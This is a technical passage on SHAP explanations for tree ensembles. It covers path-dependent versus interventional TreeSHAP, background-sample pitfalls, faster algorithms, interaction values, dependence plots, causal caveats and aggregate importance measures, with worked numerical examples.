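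This method's running time grows with the number of cases multiplied by the number of background rows. Explaining 1,000 houses with 100 background rows and 500 trees requires 50 million comparisons, each between one house and one background row in one tree. Path-dependent TreeSHAP requires only 500,000 passes through a tree, one per house per tree, although each pass takes more work.

### Identical trees with different explanations

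The speed of path-dependent TreeSHAP comes at a cost. Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, construct two trees that give the same prediction for every possible row but receive different SHAP values. The training data have 2,500 rows and two features, each with a low and a high value:

| | x2 low | x2 high |
|---|---|---|
| x1 low | 500 rows, output 10 | 250 rows, output −5 |
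| x1 high | 250 rows, output −5 | 1,500 rows, output 10 |

Tree A tests x1 and then x2, and tree B tests them in the opposite order. Both have the four cells as their leaves. The base value is (500 × 10 − 250 × 5 − 250 × 5 + 1,500 × 10) / 2,500 = 7. The case to explain is low on both features, so its prediction is 10 and its SHAP values must add up to 10 − 7 = 3.

Suppose only x1 is known. In tree A, the first test uses x1 and sends the case to the branch with 750 rows. The second test uses the missing x2, so the algorithm averages over the two leaves of that branch:

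(500 × 10 − 250 × 5) / 750 = 5.

In tree B, the first test uses the missing x2, which is low for 750 of the 2,500 rows and high for 1,750. The algorithm goes down both branches with these weights and then follows x1 to its low side, where it finds outputs of 10 and −5:

(750 × 10 − 1,750 × 5) / 2,500 = −0.5.

If only x2 is known, the two trees swap results. The marginal rule does not depend on the order of the tests. With x1 fixed at its low value and x2 taken from all 2,500 rows, the average output is −0.5, and the same calculation for x2 also gives −0.5.

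| Known features | Tree A, path-dependent | Tree B, path-dependent | Either tree, marginal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| x1 only | 5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| x2 only | −0.5 | 5 | −0.5 |
| x1 and x2 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The SHAP value of x1 is the average of what it adds when it comes first and when it comes second:

- Tree A, path-dependent: ½ × [(5 − 7) + (10 + 0.5)] = +4.25
- Tree B, path-dependent: ½ × [(−0.5 − 7) + (10 − 5)] = −1.25
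- Either tree, marginal: ½ × [(−0.5 − 7) + (10 + 0.5)] = +1.5

If the software happened to fit tree A, an analyst would report that x1 raised the prediction, but with tree B the analyst would report that x1 lowered it. More data would not help, because as the sample grows, the share of rows in each cell settles at its true value and the answer for tree A stays at 4.25. Liu and colleagues call the path-dependent variant inconsistent in this statistical sense, which is unrelated to the consistency property that Lundberg and Lee proved.

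The table also shows that the discrepancy arises because path-dependent TreeSHAP applies the conditional rule to the feature at the top of the tree and the marginal rule to the feature below it. In tree A, the value of 5 for x1 is an average over the rows in which x1 is low, as the conditional rule prescribes, while the value of −0.5 for x2 is the marginal one. If the features were independent, the two rules would agree and the order of the tests would not matter.

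A forest can reduce this problem because the random choice of features at each node varies the order of the tests. In a forest with equal numbers of trees like A and B, the path-dependent value would be halfway between the marginal and the conditional SHAP values. Both values are 1.5 in this example because the two features play identical roles, so the forest would give the marginal answer. This result is not guaranteed in real forests, because a feature that predicts the target strongly tends to be tested near the top of a tree whenever it is available, and deeper trees can mix the two rules in more complicated ways.

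### The size of the error on real data

Liu and colleagues also measured the discrepancy on boosted trees, ensembles in which each tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. In simulations with two features and a correlation of 0.3, the error of the path-dependent values did not shrink as background rows were added, while the error of exact marginal calculations fell substantially. With eight features, the path-dependent values were noticeably worse at a correlation of 0.7. They were less accurate than the marginal calculations even when the features were uncorrelated, because the average at each node uses only the training rows that reached it.

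For real data, they used a public collection of 35 regression datasets and trees at most five levels deep. They compared the main effects and interactions that make up SHAP values rather than the SHAP values themselves. Under the marginal rule, a feature's SHAP value is the sum of its main effect, half of each interaction with one other feature, a third of each interaction with two others, and so on. For each dataset, they calculated the average absolute size of the leading main effects and interactions and compared the path-dependent results with marginal results that used all the training rows as background.

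On 8 of the 35 datasets, the path-dependent method had an error of more than 30 percent in at least one of the leading effects. On California house prices, it estimated the main effect of latitude at 53,530 dollars instead of 93,530, and it underestimated the interaction between latitude and longitude by a similar percentage. These two features are strongly dependent because California runs from north-west to south-east. On data on superconductor properties, the method overestimated one effect by 73 percent. Errors in different effects may partly cancel when they combine into a SHAP value, so these figures do not directly measure the errors in SHAP values.

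Smaller errors can still change a ranking. For house prices in King County, Washington, living area had a slightly larger main effect than the building's grade ($64,580 against $61,040). The path-dependent method reversed the order, giving $74,220 for living area and $75,760 for grade. A marginal calculation with only 100 background rows also reversed it.

Liu and colleagues ran the same comparison on classification datasets, bringing the total to 96. The path-dependent method was off by more than 30 percent on 33 of them. Marginal calculations were off by that much on 18 datasets with 50 background rows and on 9 with 100 rows. Even a small sample of real rows was therefore usually better than the counts stored in the trees. The models were all shallow boosted trees, so we can't tell from them how large the errors would be in a random forest of deep trees. Interventional TreeSHAP is the safer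 choice if the background sample is large enough.

### Software and the size of the background

Most analysts compute SHAP values for trees with TreeExplainer, a tool in the Python package shap. Laberge and Pequignot noted in 2022 that the package uses interventional TreeSHAP by default when the analyst supplies a background dataset. Without one, it uses path-dependent TreeSHAP, which relies on the training-sample counts stored in the trees. Two analysts can therefore get different SHAP values from the same forest if only one of them supplies a background dataset.

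According to Nadel and Wettenstein, the package also supports a background of at most 100 rows and uses only the first 100 of a larger table. Liu and colleagues had to modify its code to use more. If the table is sorted by price from lowest to highest, the first 100 rows are the cheapest houses, and every SHAP value measures a difference from cheap houses. Drawing a random sample of 100 rows before calling the package avoids this problem.

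A random sample still brings some noise. If the forest's predictions have a standard deviation of 80,000, the average prediction for 100 random rows typically misses the true average by about 8,000. Liu and colleagues suggest comparing the results for 100 rows with those for 200. An analyst can do this within the limit, because marginal SHAP values are averages over background rows. Averaging two runs on separate sets of 100 rows gives exactly the values for all 200 rows. Averaging ten such runs gives the values for 1,000 rows and reduces the typical error in the base value to about 2,500.

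For large backgrounds, newer algorithms avoid comparing every case with every background row. Liu and colleagues timed several methods on a model with 20 trees of depth 5, using the same 8,000 rows as both cases and background. Interventional TreeSHAP in a modified version of shap took 295 seconds. Their own method, FastPD, and a 2023 algorithm by Zern and others each took about 1.3 seconds. Path-dependent TreeSHAP took 0.09 seconds, which helps explain its popularity.

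Nadel and Wettenstein's Python package, Woodelf, achieves a similar saving by grouping rows into patterns. At each leaf, a row's pattern is the set of tests on the path that it passes, and nothing else about the row matters. Six tests give at most 64 patterns, so five million background rows reduce to 64 counts. Woodelf computes the SHAP values for each combination of a case pattern and a background pattern, weights them by the counts and stores the result. To explain a case, it finds the case's pattern at each leaf and looks up the stored values. The running time then grows with the number of cases plus the number of background rows, instead of their product.

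Woodelf took 162 seconds on an ordinary processor and 16 seconds on a graphics processor in a test with 100 boosted trees of depth 6. The test used a network-intrusion dataset with about 3 million cases, 4.9 million background rows and 127 features. The fastest earlier method took 44 minutes, and the shap package would need an estimated eight years.

Depth is the weak point of this approach, because the number of relevant pattern combinations triples with each additional test. It is 729 at depth 6 but more than 14 million at depth 15. Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker (2026), in *WOODELF-HD*, found regularities in the stored tables that allow the work to roughly double with each level instead. They tested the new version on a fraud dataset with 118,108 cases, 472,432 background rows and 100 boosted trees, on a machine with 50 gigabytes of memory:

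| Maximum depth | shap package (estimated) | Woodelf | Woodelf-HD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 33 days | 12 seconds | 14 seconds |
| 12 | 97 days | 58 minutes | 104 seconds |
| 15 | 134 days | 36 hours (estimated) | 285 seconds |
| 21 | 209 days | out of memory | 3 hours |

Woodelf-HD also merges all tests on the same feature along a path, so the length of a pattern is the number of different features on the path. This helps when the data has few features. With eight features, a leaf has at most 256 patterns, however deep the tree is.

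The estimated running times for shap look prohibitive because they assume the full background of 472,432 rows. Running time is proportional to the number of background rows, so the job at depth 21 would take about an hour with 100 rows. Several runs of shap, each with a random batch of 100 background rows, are therefore a reasonable choice for a deep forest and a few thousand cases. Woodelf is more attractive when the background must be large and the trees have moderate depth. Its published timings are all for boosted trees, though the method applies to any decision tree.

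### Very deep trees

Random forests usually have deep trees, and the depth can be greater than the number of leaves suggests. A balanced tree with 512 leaves is nine levels deep. In *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026) trained boosted trees with a limit of 512 leaves on four datasets, letting each tree grow wherever the next split helped most. The deepest paths contained 20 to 52 splits.

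Path-dependent TreeSHAP can fail numerically on deep trees. In one experiment, models were trained on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 784-pixel pictures of clothing, with gradually increasing maximum depth. Each model was checked for how far its SHAP values were from adding up to the prediction minus the base value. The standard algorithm became unstable beyond a depth of 32. GPUTreeSHAP, a version for graphics processors, does not handle trees deeper than 32 levels.

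The cause is the list of totals by coalition size. A path with 40 features has about 138 billion coalitions of size 20, and the numbers in the algorithm's intermediate steps grow accordingly. The algorithm adds and subtracts these numbers to get each SHAP value. Computers store only a limited number of digits, so when two large numbers almost cancel, the difference is mostly rounding error. These errors add up over thousands of leaves.

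The list has one entry for each different feature on the path, however often the path tests it. A forest trained on ten columns therefore never produces long lists, even if its trees are 40 levels deep. The danger is greatest for deep trees trained on tables with many columns. The experiment used XGBoost, a package for boosted trees, not random forests, but a forest with very deep trees and hundreds of columns could have the same problem. Interventional TreeSHAP doesn't use such a list because it takes each leaf's weight from a precomputed table.

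Quadrature-TreeSHAP avoids the list with a different formula for the same values. Suppose each of the other features joins the coalition independently with probability p. The Shapley value of feature i is then its expected contribution, averaged over all values of p from 0 to 1. For floor area in the leaf that predicts 300 thousand, the formula gives

300 × (1 − 0.5) × ∫ [0.4 (1 − p)] × [0.2 (1 − p) + p] dp = 14,

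where the integral runs from 0 to 1. The first bracket is the average factor for age and the second is the one for location. This is the same result as before, without any sorting by size.

The expression inside the integral is a polynomial in p, so Gauss-Legendre quadrature, a standard technique, can integrate it exactly from its values at a few well-chosen points. Eight points are enough for paths with up to 16 different features. For longer paths the result is approximate, but in the experiments its error was below the rounding error of the output. All the factors in the calculation are positive, so no large numbers have to cancel.

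The method is also faster. On 12 XGBoost models with 1,000 rows to explain, it was between 1.06 and 10.59 times as fast as the earlier code on a CPU, with a median of 3.84. On a GPU, it was between 1.84 and 6.95 times as fast. The developers merged the CPU version into XGBoost for the release after 3.2.0. The shap package also benefits, because it calls XGBoost's code to compute path-dependent values for XGBoost models. A random forest from another library does not benefit from this change. Although the new method removes the numerical errors, it still computes path-dependent values, so trees A and B would still get +4.25 and −1.25 for x1.

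### Checking the sum

Local accuracy requires the base value plus the SHAP values to equal the forest's prediction for every explained row. The analyst can test this by calling the forest directly and comparing its prediction with the sum. Small differences are normal because many implementations return numbers with about seven significant digits. For a house at 310,000, the two may differ by a few hundredths. A difference of several hundred means something has gone wrong. The explanation may belong to an earlier version of the forest, the columns may be in a different order, or the model may predict the logarithm of the price while the analyst compares the result with the price itself. The test also reveals numerical failure in deep trees, which Wettenstein and colleagues detected with the same equation. It takes almost no compute, so it makes sense to run it on every explained row and look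 at the largest difference, because an average can hide a few bad rows.

Passing the test does not show that the credit went to the right features. In the four-cell example, tree A gives 7 + 4.25 − 1.25 = 10, tree B gives 7 − 1.25 + 4.25 = 10 and the marginal rule gives 7 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 10. All three pass, although they do not all give x1 the same sign. The equation holds for any value function that starts at the base value and ends at the prediction, so it checks the arithmetic but not how missing features are handled.

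Checking that the base value and SHAP values add up to the prediction also fails to detect a wrong background. Suppose the forest's average prediction over the whole sample is 250,000, but the table is sorted by price and the package has used only the first 100 rows, for which the average prediction is 120,000. For a house predicted at 310,000, the SHAP values then add up to 190,000 instead of 60,000, and the equation still holds exactly. Comparing the base value with the forest's average prediction over all the rows intended as the background reveals this error. With interventional TreeSHAP, the two should agree up to rounding if the package used all those rows, and differ only by sampling error if it used a random sample of them. With path-dependent TreeSHAP, the base value of a forest usually differs slightly from the average prediction over the training data, because each tree's counts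 come from its own resampled set of rows.

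## Reading the sign and size of a single SHAP value

Under the Shapley rule, a feature's value in this row counts as raising the prediction relative to the base value if its SHAP value is positive, and as lowering it if its SHAP value is negative. For the house predicted at 310,000, the SHAP value of −15,000 for age describes this house's age, in this forest, compared with these background houses. It does not mean that age lowers prices in general, or that the forest would predict 15,000 more if the house were newer.

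SHAP values have the unit of the model's output, which may not be the unit the analyst has in mind. If the forest predicts the logarithm of the price, a value of +0.10 raises the predicted price by about 10.5 percent. For classifiers built with XGBoost, the shap package uses log-odds by default. A contribution of +1 then raises a probability from 50 to 73 percent, but only from 95 to 98 percent.

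### Waterfall plots

A waterfall plot shows the SHAP values of one prediction as a chain of horizontal bars, from the base value at the bottom to the prediction at the top. Red bars move the total to the right and blue bars move it to the left. The SHAP package sorts the bars by size, with the largest at the top. For the house, the total starts at the base value of 250,000, falls to 235,000 with age, then rises to 265,000 with location and to 310,000 with floor area.

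Only the two ends of the chain are outputs of the value function. The totals between them depend on the order of the bars, and the 235,000 is not what the forest would predict if only the age were known. When the table has many columns, the bottom bar can hide larger contributions that cancel out. The plot has ten rows by default, and the package adds the smallest contributions together in one of them, so +4,000 and −3,800 appear as +200.

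In an example from SHAP's *waterfall plot* documentation, a model predicts whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year, and one person's capital gain of 2,174 dollars sharply lowers the predicted probability. The plot contains only one value of capital gain, so it can't show whether capital gains in general lower the prediction, or how a small gain compares with none. Plotting the SHAP values of many people shows that a small gain lowers the prediction more than no gain at all.

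### The same value against two backgrounds

In a linear model, a feature's marginal SHAP value is the slope times the difference between the feature's value and its background mean, so its sign depends on the background. With a slope of 2 and a feature value of 80, the SHAP value is 2 × (80 − 50) = +60 if the background mean is 50, but 2 × (80 − 90) = −20 if the mean is 90. The model and the row are the same in both cases, and raising the feature by one unit always adds 2 to the output. The −20 means that 80 is below the background mean, not that raising the feature lowers the output.

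The sign of a SHAP value can change with the background data even when the model's slope stays the same. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) uses the model f = x1 − x2², with independent features, for a person whose x2 is 4. If x2 is spread evenly between 2 and 5 in the background, the average of x2² is 13 and the SHAP value of x2 is −16 + 13 = −3. If the spread is from 2 to 8, the average is 28 and the SHAP value is +12. The slope at x2 = 4 is −8 in both cases, so lowering x2 raises the score whatever the sign of the SHAP value. With path-dependent TreeSHAP, the sign can also depend on the order of the tests in the trees, so the examples that follow use marginal values.

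### A positive value where an increase lowers the prediction

In a linear model, an analyst who knows the background mean can still work out the direction of the effect from the sign. Interactions between features remove even that. Liu and colleagues use the function

f = x1 + 2·x1·x2.

Suppose both features average zero and are uncorrelated, so the base value is 0. For a case with x1 = 1 and x2 = −0.8, the prediction is 1 − 1.6 = −0.6. If only x1 is known, the average output is 1, because x2 averages zero. If only x2 is known, the average output is 0.

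| | Credit to x1 | Credit to x2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 first, then x2 | 1 − 0 = +1 | −0.6 − 1 = −1.6 |
| x2 first, then x1 | −0.6 − 0 = −0.6 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Average (SHAP value) | +0.2 | −0.8 |

The SHAP value of x1 is +0.2, yet raising x1 lowers the prediction. With x2 at −0.8, each extra unit of x1 changes the output by 1 + 2 × (−0.8) = −0.6. Replacing x1 with background values while keeping x2 raises the average output from −0.6 to 0, so +0.2 is also not the amount the prediction would lose without x1.

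The SHAP value of +0.2 for x1 is the average of two comparisons. Learning that x1 = 1 raises the expected output when x2 is unknown, but lowers it when x2 is known to be −0.8, as it is in the case being explained. To find out how the forest would respond to ten more square metres, an analyst needs to add them to the row and run one extra prediction, which no SHAP value can replace.

### Separating the interactions

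Interaction values make the compromise visible. For two features, the interaction is what remains of the joint effect after subtracting what each feature does on its own:

v(both) − v(x1 only) − v(x2 only) + v(neither) = −0.6 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −1.6.

Each feature receives half of this. The SHAP value of x1 is therefore +0.2, a main effect of +1 plus an interaction share of −0.8, and that of x2 is −0.8, a main effect of 0 plus the same share. An analyst who sees the +1 and −0.8 for x1 separately has a warning that the response to x1 depends on x2. The total of +0.2 alone does not give that warning.

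The two parts can also cancel completely. Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2022), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, use the function x1 + x2 + 2·x1·x2, with standardised features and a correlation of 0.3. At x1 = 1 and x2 = −0.7, x1 has a main effect of +0.4 and an interaction share of −0.4, so its SHAP value is zero. The model still responds to x1, since increasing it by one unit would lower the output by 0.4. The dummy axiom guarantees that a feature the model never uses gets zero, but the model may still use a feature whose SHAP value is zero. *Null importance* (2026) explains more generally that contributions that are positive in some coalitions and negative in others can cancel in the average.

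With more than two features, Lundberg and colleagues define the interaction value of features i and j as

Φᵢⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 2)! / (2 (d − 1)!) ] × [ v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S) ],

where the sum runs over the coalitions S that contain neither feature. The result is a table with a row and a column for every feature. The main effect of feature i is its SHAP value minus all its interaction values, so each row of the table adds up to the feature's SHAP value. For trees, the algorithm computes SHAP values twice per feature, once with that feature always known and once with it always missing. With 30 features this takes very roughly 60 times as long as the SHAP values alone.

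A table of pairwise interaction values has no entry for an interaction among three features, so the formula spreads it over the other entries. Suppose a model's only effect is a three-way interaction of 12. Each of the three features has a SHAP value of 4, which the formula splits into two interaction values of 3 and a "main effect" of −2, although no feature has any effect on its own. A small main effect is therefore weak evidence about how a feature acts alone, particularly in a forest of deep trees, which can contain high-order interactions.

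A full functional decomposition gives every group of features its own term. Hiabu and colleagues write the prediction as a constant, plus a curve for each feature (its main effect), a surface for each pair, and further terms for larger groups. Each curve depends on only one feature, so two houses with the same floor area always get the same main effect for floor area, though their SHAP values for it can differ.

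In a model of bicycle rentals, Hiabu and colleagues found that the feature "working day" had no main effect and mattered only in combination with other features. Working days had more rentals in the morning and fewer around noon and at night. The SHAP value for "working day" can therefore be positive at eight in the morning and negative at noon, and neither sign describes working days in general.

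Hiabu and colleagues conclude that, when features are correlated, a local explanation has no meaningful interpretation unless it specifies every interaction. That requirement is fair for readers who want to know how the model behaves, but too strict for those who only want to know how the Shapley rule divides a prediction. It is also hard to meet, because a path that tests 15 different features can produce 32,767 main effects and interactions. The exact decomposition therefore suits shallow trees far better than a typical random forest. Liu and colleagues suggest keeping only the main effects and pairwise interactions, and reporting the average difference between this shortened model and the original.

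### Dependence plots

A dependence plot takes less computation to look for interactions, because it uses SHAP values the analyst already has. Each point is one row of data, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. A rising cloud of points suggests that higher values go with higher predictions. A sudden step suggests a threshold, which is common in forests because each tree compares features with fixed cut-offs. If the points for buildings from before 1950 lie around −10,000 and those for later buildings around +5,000, many trees probably have a cut-off near 1950.

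Interactions appear as vertical spread. If two people have the same blood pressure but different SHAP values for it, the difference must come from their other features. Lundberg and colleagues plotted the SHAP values for systolic blood pressure in a model of 20-year mortality, trained on 9,932 people, and coloured each point by age. High blood pressure raised the predicted risk more for younger people than for older ones. Subtracting the interaction values removed almost all of the vertical spread, most of which came from the interaction with age.

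A feature can have large SHAP values without a stable positive or negative trend. *φ-Table* (2025) lists symmetric responses, thresholds and interactions among the reasons. Indoor temperature in a comfort model would be one example, since both cold and heat lower predicted comfort.

Even when a feature's SHAP values clearly rise with the feature, raising it for one person can lower the model's prediction. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor using a model of heart disease. A 43-year-old patient has a SHAP value of −0.22 for age, and the dependence plot rises to about zero at 53. The doctor may conclude that the model would give this patient a higher risk at 53. But the paper shows a patient whose predicted risk fell when only their age was raised, even though the SHAP values for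 age rise with age among similar patients.

The function x1 + 2·x1·x2 behaves the same way. With x2 fixed at −0.8:

| | x1 = 1 | x1 = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP value of x1 | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| SHAP value of x2 | −0.8 | −1.6 |
| Prediction | −0.6 | −1.2 |

A dependence plot for x1 shows only the first row, whose values rise. The prediction falls because the SHAP value of x2 changes, even though x2 itself does not. The plot matches the model's response exactly only if the model is additive, meaning a sum of single-feature functions. A random forest is rarely additive over the whole dataset, but it may be nearly additive among similar data rows.

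Günther and colleagues propose a check for this. They take the 50 rows most similar to the case, vary the feature in each while holding the other features fixed, and record the largest and smallest change in the prediction. These changes form a band around the dependence plot. If the band is narrow and slopes upwards, an increase in the feature raises the prediction for all these rows. If it is wide, the plot does not reliably show how the prediction responds to the feature. The check requires only extra predictions, so it is practical for a forest. However, some of the altered rows may be unrealistic.

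Looking at neighbouring rows also guards against reading too much into one value. In another of their examples, the SHAP value for age was positive for some patients and negative for others, even though all of them were nearly the same age as the patient being explained and similar in other respects.

### From the model to the world

Rerunning the forest with a changed feature shows how its prediction responds, but the real outcome may respond differently, even if the forest predicts accurately. Dillon, LaRiviere, Lundberg and colleagues demonstrate this in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in the shap package's documentation. They simulated 10,000 customers of a subscription service, trained a boosted-tree model to predict who would renew, and compared the SHAP values with the true effects, which they knew from the simulation.

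| Feature | Trend in its SHAP values | True effect on renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported | Upward | None |
| Discount | Downward | Slightly positive |
| Advertising spend | Upward | None |
| Sales calls | Upward, but too weak | Positive |
| State of the economy | Upward | Positive |

The discount's SHAP value has the wrong sign because the table omits the customer's need for the product. In the simulation, customers with a need score of 0 get an average discount of 25 percent, and those with a score of 1 get 19 percent. The extra need directly adds 1.26 to the log-odds of renewing, while the smaller discount subtracts only about 0.02. Customers with smaller discounts therefore renew more often, even though discounts make renewal more likely. This pattern is valid for forecasting revenue, but a manager who cut discounts because of it would lose customers.

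SHAP values misstate the effect of advertising spend for a different reason. Advertising spend depends on how much customers use the product and how recently it was upgraded, both of which affect renewal. All three columns are in the data, but the model can use advertising as a summary of the other two. A random forest can make the same error, because advertising is a good substitute for usage at nodes where the random draw leaves usage out. SHAP values understate the effect of sales calls because part of that effect passes through the customer's other interactions with the company, which have their own column. They reflect the economy's effect correctly because the economy is independent of everything else, measured or not.

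Dillon and colleagues corrected the advertising result with double machine learning. This method predicts both advertising and renewal from the other features, then tests whether their unexplained parts are related. It found no evidence that advertising affected renewal (p = 0.85). It still estimated a large negative effect for discounts, because it cannot adjust for an unmeasured need.

### Causal versions of SHAP

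Several variants of SHAP build causal knowledge into the value function. *Causal Shapley Values* uses real-world interventions, in which setting one feature also changes the features it influences, so a feature's Shapley value can include its indirect effects. Marginal SHAP values contain only direct effects, because changing one input leaves the others unchanged.

The paper illustrates the difference with bicycle rentals. Suppose a model ignores the season and predicts 100 more rentals than average for each degree above the yearly mean of 12. Winter days average 4 degrees and autumn days 14. On a day with 13 degrees, the prediction is 100 above average in either season, but the credit differs:

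| | Season, marginal | Temperature, marginal | Season, causal | Temperature, causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter day | 0 | +100 | −400 | +500 |
| Autumn day | 0 | +100 | +100 | 0 |

If the season comes first, winter lowers the expected prediction by 800, and the mild temperature then adds 900. If the temperature comes first, it adds 100 and the season adds nothing. The causal values average the two orders. They reflect that 13 degrees is warm for winter and slightly cool for autumn, and many people would want an explanation to show this. But they also give the season −400 in a model that doesn't use it, so they are a poor guide to which columns the model uses.

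These values still explain the model's output. If the model has learned that discounts reduce renewals, setting the discount in the causal graph does not correct it. The do-Shapley value, which *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) studies, replaces the model's output with the outcome itself:

v(S) = E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)].

Causal versions of SHAP relate a model's explanation to the process that generated the data, but the analyst must know far more to use them. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) assumes a known causal graph. It also criticises marginal and conditional SHAP for misrepresenting the process that generated the data. That objection is fair only when an analyst uses them to explain that process. *Causal SHAP* (2025) infers the graph from the data with the PC algorithm, which looks for features that become independent once others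 are known. The standard form of the algorithm assumes that no unmeasured feature influences two of the measured ones.

Even with a correct graph, a causal variant may not isolate the effect that passes along one link, such as the one from sales calls to other interactions. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) notes that most causal variants cannot do this because they intervene on whole features.

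Sarpong and Commey warn that studies rarely state the assumptions that would make an attribution causal, and that the data satisfy them even more rarely. Martin and Haufe's method assumes that there are no hidden common causes, but in the discount example the customer's need is one. To find out whether discounts work, the company would do better to offer them to randomly chosen customers and compare their renewal rate with that of the other customers.

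## Averaging SHAP values over many cases

A SHAP value describes one prediction. To describe a forest's behaviour over a table, analysts compute SHAP values for many rows and average them for each feature. They can average the signed values over all rows or within a group, or they can average the absolute values. The same feature can look irrelevant, harmful or important depending on the choice.

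The four-cell tree, which has a base value of 7, shows how far apart the averages can be. These are its marginal SHAP values:

| Cell | Share of rows | Output | SHAP value of x1 | SHAP value of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 low, x2 low | 20% | 10 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| x1 low, x2 high | 10% | −5 | −9 | −3 |
| x1 high, x2 low | 10% | −5 | −3 | −9 |
| x1 high, x2 high | 60% | 10 | +1.5 | +1.5 |

The mean SHAP value for x1 over all rows is 0.2 × 1.5 − 0.1 × 9 − 0.1 × 3 + 0.6 × 1.5 = 0. Over the rows where x1 is low, it is −2. The mean absolute SHAP value for x1 over all rows is 2.4.

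### Why the signed mean is zero

The signed mean is zero here because the explained rows are also the background rows. Under the marginal rule, this makes the signed mean SHAP value exactly zero for every feature of every model.

The proof uses Merrick and Taly's result that a marginal SHAP value is the average of the values computed with each background row alone. Let φᵢ(x, z) be the credit of feature i when x is the case and z is the only background row. Suppose the features are switched one at a time from their values in z to their values in x. Then φᵢ(x, z) is the change in output caused by switching feature i, averaged over all orders of switching.

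Running any order backwards leads from x to z through the same intermediate rows. Each feature's credit keeps its size and changes its sign. Since the reverse of every order is also an order, the averages satisfy

φᵢ(z, x) = −φᵢ(x, z).

In the four-cell tree, for example, a case with low x1 and high x2 has an output of −5, and a background row that is high on both has an output of 10. Only x1 differs, so x1 gets a SHAP value of −15. If the two rows trade places, x1 gets +15.

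With n rows, the signed mean of feature i is

(1/n²) × Σ φᵢ(x, z), summed over all rows x and all rows z.

The sum contains every pair of different rows in both directions, so these terms cancel. A row compared with itself contributes zero, which completes the proof.

A signed mean over the whole table therefore doesn't show the direction of a feature's effect. A nonzero mean shows that the explained rows differ from the background rows. Suppose an analyst explains 1,000 houses with an average prediction of 250,000, using a random background of 100 houses whose average prediction happens to be 242,000. The signed means of all features then add up to 8,000, only because of which houses were drawn for the background.

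The conditional rule also gives a signed mean of zero. For any coalition, the conditional expectation averaged over all rows equals the average prediction, so adding a feature doesn't change the expectation on average.

Path-dependent TreeSHAP mixes the two rules and loses this property. In the version of the tree that tests x1 first, v(S) averages 7 over all rows when only x1 is known, but 3.7 when only x2 is known. On average, x1 adds 7 − 7 = 0 when it comes first and 7 − 3.7 = 3.3 when it comes second. The signed mean is therefore +1.65 for x1 and −1.65 for x2. If the tree tests x2 first, the signs swap.

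### Averages within a group

Signed means become informative when the explained rows are only part of the background. Averaging the local accuracy equation over a group gives

group's average prediction = base value + sum of the features' signed means in the group.

The rows with low x1 have an average prediction of 5, which is 2 below the base value. The signed mean in this group is −2 for x1 and 0 for x2, so x1 accounts for the whole difference. The same calculation can explain why the forest's predictions for houses in one district average 300,000 when the base value is 250,000. The signed means might be +35,000 for location, +20,000 for floor area and −5,000 for age.

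A group mean can still misrepresent most of the group. Two thirds of the rows with low x1 have a SHAP value of +1.5 for x1, but the remaining third have −9, which makes the mean negative. Reporting the share of positive values alongside the mean prevents this misreading.

An analyst can also compare two populations, such as this year's listings and last year's, by using last year's as the background. If the average prediction rose from 240,000 to 250,000, the mean signed SHAP values split the 10,000 increase among the features. Mean signed values computed against different backgrounds measure different things, so they are not comparable in a single ranking.

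### Mean absolute SHAP

Most rankings of features use mean absolute SHAP:

Iⱼ = (1/n) × Σ |SHAP value of feature j in row i|, summed over the n explained rows.

If floor area has a score of 30,000, it moves a prediction by 30,000 on average, up or down. *Decoding Extrahepatic Targeting of Lipid Nanoparticles with Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026) follows common practice and computes this score on held-out test rows for a random forest, a boosted-tree model and a logistic regression. It then combines the three results into a consensus ranking.

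The same study had extra columns that marked missing values, and it merged their contributions with those of the original features. The result of such a merger depends on whether the analyst adds the SHAP values before or after taking absolute values. If a feature gets +5,000 in some row and its marker gets −5,000, their joint contribution is zero, but adding the absolute values gives 10,000. Adding the signed values first is better because it shows how much the two columns together moved the prediction.

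Mean absolute SHAP has the same problems as the values it averages. In the four-cell tree, x1 and x2 play identical roles, so their scores should be equal. Marginal values give both a score of 2.4, but path-dependent values give 3.3 to x1 and 2.0 to x2 if the tree tests x1 first.

The score has no direction, and some important features have none to report. *φ-Table* proves this with a model of the form

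f = a × (x1² − average of x1²) + c × x2,

where x1 and x2 are independent and x1 is symmetric around zero. If both follow a standard normal distribution, a = 2 and c = 1, mean absolute SHAP is 1.94 for x1 and 0.80 for x2. Yet a linear regression of the model's output on the two features gives x1 a coefficient of zero, because high and low values of x1 raise the output equally.

The paper therefore proposes a table that lists such regression coefficients next to the SHAP scores, along with a measure of how well the regression reproduces the model's output. In this example the regression would explain only 11 percent of the variance in that output, so its coefficients miss most of what the model does.

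A high score also doesn't mean that a feature improves predictions. Suppose the true outcome is x, but a model predicts x + n, where n is a column of noise that is always +3 or −3. The mean absolute SHAP value of n is 3, but removing n from the model would reduce the mean squared error from 9 to 0.

To find out which features help prediction, an analyst needs a measure based on the model's error, such as Breiman's shuffling test. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* describes two others, SAGE and SPVIM, which keep Shapley's formula but redefine a coalition's value as how well its features predict the outcome, measured for example by the share of variance explained. Features that are only noise then receive no credit.

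A positive score is also not evidence of statistical significance. Absolute values cannot cancel, so a feature that affects any of the explained predictions will usually score above zero even if it is random. The same paper notes that no methods existed for putting confidence intervals on mean absolute SHAP, and it develops some. One obstacle is that the absolute value function has a kink at zero, which standard statistical theory cannot handle. The method therefore replaces the function with a smooth curve that gets closer to it as the sample grows. These intervals concern the true relationship between features and outcome, not one particular forest.

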